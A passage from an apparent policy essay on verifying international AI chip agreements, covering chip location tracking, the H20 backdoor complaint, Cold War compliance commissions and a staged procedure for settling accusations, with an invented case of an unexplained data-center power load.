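Nvidia already offers a partial version of this for free. Its Fleet Intelligence software runs on a customer's servers and reports the chips' condition and location. Nvidia says the program only reads data and that anyone can inspect its source code. The software can confirm the identity of chips from the two newest generations, but not of the older Hopper chips, which include the H100.

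On November 30, 2026, Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" (companies that specialize in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use the software. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reported that it covered more than 100,000 chips, about half a percent of the 20.2 million that Koopmanschap and Barten count. Nvidia also plans physical checks after delivery. But it has not said when the requirement takes effect or how it will verify locations during government audits, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026).

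Congress may soon require some form of tracking. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reported in early December that congressional leaders had agreed to include the Chip Security Act in the annual defense bill, which had not yet passed. The act would require a way to track the location or inventory of advanced chips sent abroad. It might not lead to signal-delay checks, because the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (July 2025) also accepted periodic on-site audits or certificates from an American company that controls the chips.

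In March 2026, the chip industry's trade association called the requirements untested and potentially unworkable. But Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could comply, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). Nvidia has not confirmed this.

### The H20 backdoor complaint

Location checks can themselves provoke accusations. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain possible backdoors in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market under American export rules. A backdoor is a hidden way around a system's normal security. Nvidia replied that its products have no backdoors that would allow remote access or control, according to Taipei Times (2025).

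China had some reason to worry about tracking. American lawmakers had introduced the Chip Security Act that May, and days after the complaint Kratsios confirmed that the US government was discussing changes to chips or software to improve location tracking. But these were plans for future products, and the regulator published no technical evidence about the H20. China also had an interest in steering buyers toward Chinese chips, so it is unclear whether the complaint was sincere.

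Nvidia faced the same difficulty as a state accused of having a hidden data center. The H100, a related chip, has 80 billion transistors, and it is hard to prove that none of them serves a secret purpose. Nvidia could much more easily have refuted a charge that named a particular function or piece of software.

Checking a chip's location does not require the power to switch it off. *The Chip Security Act*, from the CAIS Action Fund, which supports the bill, quotes a passage saying that the law does not require a kill switch. However, Foster plans to propose next year that advanced chips verify a license before they can connect, which would give whoever issues the licenses much of the control that China fears.

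A treaty could reduce this suspicion by having both sides inspect the tracking software and run the landmarks together. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a device that could work out its own location and prove only that it is in an allowed area. With such a device, B would not have to give A a map of its data centers.

### Countries that host the chips

When a Chinese company rents chips in Malaysia or Thailand, an accusation against it also implicates the host country. The host may never have joined the agreement and may not know what the customer runs. Its government can inspect the building and check customs records, but to find that out it would need the contracts and logs of the company that rents out the chips.

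The host can lose business before anyone establishes the facts. Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that American officials suspected of helping Chinese customers, rented space in a Malaysian data center. Its landlord ended the contract in April 2026 and reassigned 68.4 megawatts of capacity, according to *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* in Tom's Hardware. At 1.5 kilowatts per chip, that could power about 45,000 chips. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and the investigation was still open in November. Ending a contract may protect a landlord's reputation, but it can make it harder to recover the evidence that would clear or convict the tenant. A host country could require landlords to preserve logs and record serial numbers before any suspected tenant moves out.

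Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that his company had studied Megaspeed's deployments and "counted every one" of the chips. Nvidia sold the chips, so it is not a neutral witness. Even a perfect count would not show who was using them remotely, which matters more since the new American rules on remote access took effect on November 19.

Host countries could protect themselves by agreeing in advance to admit a joint team, perhaps led by their own inspectors. In return, the parties could hold a host responsible for where the chips are and for knowing who rents them, but not for what a customer secretly computes. The host would lose this protection if it had ignored clear warnings or obstructed the visit, so that a government could not profit from forbidden work and then plead ignorance.

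### What a clean result establishes

If inspectors find too little power, cooling and space for the alleged cluster, and no trace of removed equipment, they have refuted the charge about that building. How far A should trust a less complete result depends on how likely the visit was to catch a violator. Suppose A initially put the chance of a violation there at 10 percent. If the visit would have caught 90 percent of violators, finding nothing lowers that chance to about 1 percent. If half of the violators it would otherwise have caught could empty the building before inspectors arrived, finding nothing lowers the chance only to about 6 percent.

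The result is much weaker evidence about the rest of the country. Suppose A believes there is a 10 percent chance that B has one hidden data center, equally likely to be in any of 20 buildings. Fully clearing one building lowers the chance that B has a hidden data center anywhere from 10 percent to about 9.5 percent. A may reasonably remain suspicious of B, but it should withdraw the charge about the building it named.

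Finding every chip in a shipment shows that none has gone missing so far. The operator could still move the chips later, or may already have used them for a forbidden run without moving them. Regular location checks would help detect a later move, but checking for a forbidden run requires records of the computation.

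## Settling a technical dispute step by step

Even after a clean inspection, state A may keep accusing state B unless they have agreed who judges the result. Cankaya argues that the parties need a procedure for escalating disclosure and investigation, and that it must end by attributing each anomaly to either a technical error or malice. He leaves the design open and asks readers for ideas. Baker and colleagues come closer to a design by listing responses to ambiguous findings, from requesting clarification to shutting down the suspected state's chips.

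An agreement could build six steps from these ideas. The times and conditions in the table are an illustration.

| Step | Time allowed | What it takes to start |
|---|---|---|
| Private question | No limit | A names a site, dates and a suspicious sign |
| Reply | 2 days to acknowledge, 7 to answer | A's question |
| Focused investigation | 9 days | B has not answered, or its answer leaves the sign unexplained |
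| More intrusive access | 6 days | Investigators have found a specific discrepancy |
| Technical finding | 3 days | The investigation is over |
| Political decision | 14 days | A panel has issued its finding |

A dispute that went through every step would reach a technical finding 25 days after the question.

### Asking in private

A consultative commission is a standing body in which treaty parties privately discuss doubts about compliance. The United States and the Soviet Union set up one, the Standing Consultative Commission, in December 1972 for the ABM Treaty and a companion agreement on offensive missiles. Each side had a commissioner with a staff of advisers. Under the commission's regulations, the two commissioners took turns presiding, could write to each other between sessions, and could publish the proceedings only if both agreed.

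Two American commissioners described its work to senators in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979). The United States had raised eight questions about compliance, and the Soviet Union had raised several of its own. Three of the cases resemble disputes that an AI agreement might cause:

- In 1973 the Americans saw the Soviets building extra silos, which would have broken a freeze if they were for missiles. The Soviets said they were launch-control posts. The Americans closed the matter in early 1977, after more intelligence had supported this.
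- A Soviet air-defense radar seemed to be tracking ballistic missiles, possibly as a step toward a forbidden missile defense. The Soviets denied breaking the treaty, but the activity stopped soon after the Americans asked about it.
- The Soviets complained that large American shelters over missile silos hid the silos from satellites. The Americans said the shelters only kept out the weather, but they cut their size by almost half in 1977 and stopped using them in 1979.

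In the last two cases, the accused side changed what it was doing without admitting a violation. This would have been harder after a public accusation, because stopping would have looked like a confession.

The American government also reviewed each suspicion before the president decided whether to raise it. In 1975 analysts examined incidents in which the Soviets might have used lasers to blind American satellites. They concluded that several large fires along broken gas pipelines had caused the incidents. The government therefore never raised the matter, but newspapers still reported the incidents as a Soviet violation.

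The two commissioners were praising their own work to senators considering a new treaty, so their account may be too favorable. The commission also became less useful when relations worsened. In January 1984 President Reagan sent Congress a report on alleged Soviet violations, and the Soviets responded with a list of American ones, according to Hansard (1984). The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Soviets Open Special SALT Meeting* reported in July 1986 that the Americans planned to go through their entire case again at a special session. The commission never settled the dispute over the Krasnoyarsk radar. Its privacy rules had not changed, which suggests that such a commission works only while both sides want to keep the agreement.

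A private question also warns a violator, so B should have to preserve its records and let monitors watch the exits from the moment it receives the question. If A has good evidence of hardware that B could quickly remove, going straight to a visit might be better.

The other members need some protection against states that abuse the secrecy. The commission's staff could record the date of every question and publish how many each state asks in a year, but not the contents.

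### How much evidence to file

If states need little evidence to file a question, they can clear up small doubts early. Sidney Graybeal, the first of the two commissioners, told the senators that delay adds to suspicion and may encourage the other side to test how much it can get away with. But if filing requires no evidence at all, A could send B hundreds of questions and keep B's engineers busy answering them.

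The parties could therefore ask for little at first and more at each later step. A step is worth taking if

chance of a violation × harm of missing it > chance of innocence × harm of taking the step wrongly.

So the chance of a violation has to be at least

harm of taking the step wrongly ÷ (harm of taking it wrongly + harm of missing a violation).

If missing a violation does 100 units of harm and a needless question does 1, a 1 percent chance of a violation is enough to justify asking. If a needless investigation does 10 units, the chance must be about 9 percent to justify investigating. If punishing an innocent state does 900 units, it must be 90 percent to justify punishment. People who expect a forbidden model to cause a catastrophe would assign more harm to missing it and accept weaker evidence. Negotiators would therefore be arguing about values as well as detectors.

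When A files the question, it should also have to state what evidence would satisfy it. If B produces that evidence and A asks for more, A has to explain what has changed.

States may never raise questions about some violations. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) says that states have not requested challenge inspections when the violator's patron was a great power. It proposes that anomalies in computing should trigger a challenge automatically, so that no government has to make the accusation. This would also stop a pretextual accuser from choosing the target. However, automatic inspections would overwhelm inspectors if detectors produced many false alarms, so it seems safer for an anomaly to trigger only a question.

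### Using secret intelligence

Graybeal knew of no case in which protecting intelligence sources had stopped the United States from raising and defending a question. A senior intelligence officer served on the American delegation and advised it on what to disclose. But Graybeal warned that the Soviets might use the commission to find out what the Americans knew. He thought Soviet uncertainty about American monitoring was one of the best deterrents to cheating.

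To protect its source, A could file only a summary, such as "unusual load at site 7 since September 1". That would justify questioning B but not punishing it. A could instead show the full evidence to a few neutral experts with security clearances. Daley proposes a similar panel for testing verification methods. The panel would keep the methods secret but publish its conclusions and how uncertain they are. In a dispute, though, B could not correct mistakes in evidence it had not seen.

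A better rule might let secret intelligence justify a question or an investigation, but require a finding of guilt to rest on evidence that B can see and answer. A would then use its source to decide where inspectors should look. Some violators would escape because inspectors arrived too late or found nothing, but a state that fabricated intelligence would gain much less.

### Replying by a deadline

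The Soviet-American commission set no general deadline for answers, and the question about the silos took about two years to settle. The Vienna Document's rules on unusual military activity allow 48 hours for a reply. If the reply does not settle the matter, the state that asked can request a meeting, and later a meeting of all participating states.

Ukraine has used these rules against Russia several times. On February 11, 2022, it asked for the objectives, exact location, numbers and equipment of Russian forces near its border, and when their activity would end, according to the Kyiv Post's *Ukraine Triggers Risk Reduction Measure Through OSCE*. Russia did not reply in time. Ukraine then requested a meeting of all the states within another 48 hours, according to Ukrinform's *Ukraine requests OSCE meeting over Russia's military build-up*. Russia invaded on February 24. The deadline had quickly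 shown that Russia would not explain itself, but the rules gave the other states no way to stop Russia.

Russia's silence was not a reliable warning either. Russia had also skipped a meeting that Ukraine requested in April 2021, according to the encyclopedia article *Vienna Document*, and did not invade that spring.

A state can also reply on time but say very little. In early 2022 the Baltic states asked Belarus about a joint exercise with Russia. According to *Vienna Document*, Belarus answered that the exercise was too small to require reporting, and Estonian officials called the answer "insufficient". An AI agreement should therefore specify what a reply must contain, such as the kind of work, the chips involved, the dates and the records that would confirm these details.

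Forty-eight hours is probably too short for an operator to find a month of records, but long enough to acknowledge the question and confirm that nobody is deleting the records. If a state misses the seven-day deadline for the full answer, the next step should begin automatically, because otherwise the state could stop the procedure by not responding.

### Looking more closely

In a focused investigation, the verifier applies its usual methods more intensively to the suspicious site. Baker and colleagues suggest it could check more records, interview more employees and assign more analysts. They add that the extra cost gives B a reason to keep its records in order. Nuclear inspectors sometimes respond to an anomaly by recounting all the material in a facility, which is slow and expensive for everyone.

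If investigators find a discrepancy that these methods cannot explain, they may need to see more than B would normally show them. Baker and colleagues describe two ways to increase access gradually. A test that normally gives only a yes or no could produce a short report. A ten-kilobyte report would be far too small to contain a trillion-parameter model, which is 200 million times larger, but it could reveal part of an algorithm or some customer data. The parties could also let more people read B's declarations, starting with B's own employees, who might notice a false one. A's inspectors would read B's code only in the most serious cases.

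The main choice is whether A can demand such access itself or needs permission. Letting A demand it is quicker, which helps if B is violating the treaty. But if A can demand more after every clean result, it can keep going until it has B's secrets. In the illustrative procedure, A needs both a specific discrepancy and the approval of the panel that will issue the finding. If B has passed every check, A would have to bring new evidence.

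### Why a false accuser wants a shutdown

Baker and colleagues also suggest that, in extreme cases, the verifier could demand that B turn off some or all of its chips during the investigation. This would stop any forbidden work on those chips. A pretextual accuser would want this step most, because A benefits at once and keeps the benefit even if the panel later clears B.

At $2 per chip-hour, the rental price Baker and colleagues use in one estimate, a 70,000-chip building earns about $3.4 million a day. A 30-day shutdown would cost about $100 million, and some customers might not come back. A would only have to keep the question open for a month, without proving anything. With four such accusations a year, it could keep the building idle for a third of the time. It could also time an accusation to interrupt a rival product's launch.

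There is still a good argument for stopping some runs, because the 70,000 chips could perform 6 × 10^25 FLOP during the illustrative 25-day procedure. Daley points out that other states get no warning if they discover a forbidden run only after someone has trained and copied the model.

A narrower restriction may be enough. The Soviets accepted one in 1976, when they were late in dismantling 41 old missile launchers. They had to give up these launchers in exchange for missiles on new submarines. They admitted the delay before the Americans could raise it, and agreed that no more of the submarines would begin sea trials until they had finished dismantling the launchers. In a data center, inspectors could restrict the chips to small groups that can serve customers but not train a large model, while guards and network taps kept any finished model inside.

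If the parties allow full shutdowns, they could limit each one to seven days unless the panel extends it. They could also require A to turn off as many of its own chips as B does. A false charge would then deprive A of computing power too, but the loss would matter more to some accusers than to others, since 70,000 chips are 3.5 percent of a stock of two million and 35 percent of a stock of 200,000. Another option is for A to deposit money that goes to B if the panel clears B. But a rich government might consider $100 million a fair price for delaying a rival, so requiring the panel's approval is probably the more important safeguard.

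### Who makes the finding

The Soviet-American commission had equal delegations and no neutral member to break a deadlock. This design protects secrets, and a government is more likely to accept a result that its own delegation approved. But such a commission cannot find a violation unless the accused side agrees that it broke the rule.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues studied 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties. In treaties between two countries, the parties inspected each other 95 percent of the time, while treaties among many countries used an institution's inspectors 47 percent of the time. They argue that a neutral secretariat's findings are harder to dismiss as political. But good neutral experts may be hard to hire, since international inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior AI engineers may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Panel members may also have worked for the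 companies they are judging or hope to work for them later, so they should at least have to disclose such ties.

A mixed panel could have two members from A, two from B and three neutral experts chosen by lot from a list that both sides approved before any dispute. If finding B guilty or innocent took five votes, either side would normally have to convince all three neutral experts. If neither did, the case would remain unresolved.

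Cankaya's proposal would not allow that result, because he wants every case to end in a finding of either error or malice. A definite answer prevents a violator from using permanent doubt to escape blame. But sometimes the evidence is inconclusive. Suppose the evidence in 100 cases left a 40 percent chance of a violation in each. A panel that always cleared the accused would clear about 40 violators, and one that always convicted would condemn about 60 innocent states.

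It is better to allow a finding of "unresolved" and attach consequences short of punishment, such as six months of closer monitoring, after which the question would lapse unless new evidence appeared. A violator might still try to accumulate unresolved cases. To discourage this, Baker and colleagues suggest imposing part of the penalty, or imposing it with some probability. If each unresolved case carried a 20 percent chance of punishment, a state with five of them would have a 67 percent chance of being punished at least once. An innocent state with unreliable equipment would face the same odds, so repeated cases at one site should perhaps lead to better sensors there instead.

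The panel should state separately whether B broke the rule, what caused the suspicious sign and whether B cooperated. It may be able to rule out a forbidden run without knowing exactly what the chips did. If B broke the rule through a mistake in its records, the other members need to know that before deciding how to respond.

### Political decisions and false charges

The panel can establish what happened, but governments have to decide what to do about it. Daley suggests graduated consequences, such as more inspections or losing access to the other side's market. Baker and colleagues recommend requiring several parties to approve any enforcement through the verification equipment, so that no single government can use the equipment to hurt a rival.

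Disputes over a term the treaty doesn't define should go to negotiators instead. In early 1975 the Americans complained about a new Soviet missile, the SS-19, which was larger than they thought the 1972 agreement should allow. But the two countries had never agreed on how large a "heavy" missile was, so the Soviets had not violated the agreement. The two countries settled the definition in their next treaty. A dispute over whether practice answers count toward a training threshold could also be resolved by negotiating a definition.

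Graybeal also warned against making the resolution of one compliance question depend on another. If A offered to drop its charge in return for a concession elsewhere, other states would learn that accusations are useful in bargaining.

Penalizing unfounded charges could silence honest accusers without stopping pretextual ones. Suppose A believes there is a 30 percent chance that B is cheating. Exposing a violation is worth 10 units to A, and the penalty for a charge that fails is 5. A's expected gain is 0.3 × 10 = 3, but its expected penalty is 0.7 × 5 = 3.5, so it stays silent. A pretextual accuser that gains 8 units from the headlines alone would still be 3 units ahead after the penalty, so it would accuse B anyway.

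Penalizing only fabricated or deliberately altered evidence avoids most of this problem. If the panel wrongly finds fabrication in 2 percent of honest charges that fail, A's expected penalty falls to 0.07. But this penalty would not apply to a pretextual accuser that used real evidence it knew to be weak. The best protection against that is to give A nothing for the charge itself, so that access and shutdowns depend on what investigators find. Baker and colleagues similarly suggest rewarding whistleblowers only if someone independently confirms their allegations.

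### An unexplained 100-megawatt load

The following case is invented. An agreement bans training runs above 10^26 FLOP and requires advance notice of those above 10^25. B has declared that a building with 70,000 chips will serve customers at 60 to 90 megawatts. On September 1 the load rises to 100 megawatts and stays there day and night.

A files a private question on September 15 and says it will be satisfied if a random sample of records confirms that the chips were serving customers. If all the chips were working on one training run at the speed assumed in the earlier examples, they would pass 10^26 FLOP on October 12, two days after the panel's deadline.

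The table shows three ways the case could end. B is innocent in the first and third.

| Date | Innocent operator | Guilty operator | Accuser who rejects every answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 17 | B acknowledges the question and preserves its records | B acknowledges the question | B acknowledges the question and preserves its records |
| September 22 | B says it moved customers there after a cooling failure at another site | B reports "higher demand" but gives no customer records | B gives the same answer as the innocent operator; A makes the charge public the next day |
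| October 1 | One of 630 sampled records fails | Records for 50,000 chips are missing; B now says it was testing equipment | One of 630 sampled records fails; A demands all customer logs |
| October 7 | No further access needed | Readings at the chips show training; B now says the work is military | A demands the model's parameters and a 30-day shutdown |
| October 10 | Panel has already found no violation of the training rules, only a late declaration | Panel finds an undeclared training run, 5 votes to 2 | Panel finds no forbidden or undeclared training, 5 votes to 2 |
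| October 24 | A has withdrawn its question | Members order B to stop the run and accept more inspections | A restricts chip sales to B anyway |

The innocent operator's explanation is easy to test because A can check part of it from outside, by seeing whether power use at the other site fell when the load rose at this one. The failed record does not change the result, since the parties had agreed to tolerate two failures in 630 checks. The panel still says that B should have updated its declaration.

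In the second ending, B is training on 50,000 chips and serving customers with the other 20,000. By October 10, the run has used about 6.7 × 10^25 FLOP, well above the level that requires notice but below the level that is banned, which it would pass around October 29. The notice rule therefore lets the panel find a violation while there is still time to stop the run.

All three of B's explanations fail. Ordinary breakdowns would not destroy the records of 50,000 chips. The parties had limited equipment tests to 24 hours, and B should have declared any military chips in advance and kept them separate. Inspectors' ability to check each explanation matters because an innocent but disorganized operator might also have given three different ones.

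The third ending begins with the same facts as the first. B passes the test that A set on September 15, but A says that the sample might be misleading and asks for more. None of A's later demands is based on a discrepancy, so the panel refuses them. The panel's finding does not prevent A from restricting chip sales. But the other members can see from the dated record that A abandoned its own test, which gives them good reason not to join the restrictions.

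A's officials may still sincerely believe that B deceived the panel, but the other members can reject the charge without settling that question.

The timetable would be too slow for a more efficient violator. If all 70,000 chips used 8-bit numbers, they could pass 10^26 FLOP around September 21, before B's reply was due. The parties would need shorter deadlines, a lower threshold for notice, or monitoring that did not depend on A becoming suspicious.

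### Signs of bad faith

Slow answers are weak evidence of guilt, even though stalling helps a guilty operator by letting its chips keep running during the dispute. The Americans took about two years to close the question about the Soviet silos, even though the Soviets had told the truth. Missed deadlines are a better sign of guilt than the total length of a dispute, especially if B had the records and did not hand them over.

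A new explanation is more suspicious when it contradicts evidence that B has already supplied. If B first says "customer traffic" and later names the customers, it has only added detail, but if it later claims that the building was empty, one of its statements must be false.

Leaks can come from either side. Before the special session of early 1975, American publications printed what they said was intelligence about Soviet violations, and the Soviets complained. A leak alone does not show that the government is acting in bad faith, because it may come from an official who opposes the government's policy. Ministers repeating the charge in public before B's deadline to answer would be stronger evidence of bad faith by A. If B is guilty, it might also leak A's question and present it as an attempt at spying.

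Growing demands are perhaps the best sign of a pretextual accuser, but an accuser with a legitimate concern may also keep objecting. The Soviets still objected after the Americans had cut the size of their silo shelters by almost half. Graybeal considered this the only legitimate compliance complaint the Soviets had raised, and even the smaller shelters could have hidden part of what had to be visible to satellites. The other members should therefore check whether B's last answer resolved the original concern. If it did, the accuser should have to give a new reason for any further demand.

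An accused state may also respond with accusations of its own, as the Soviets did in 1984. These may be true, but they do not answer the original question. The commission could open a separate case for each, with its own deadlines, so that B cannot use them to delay its reply.
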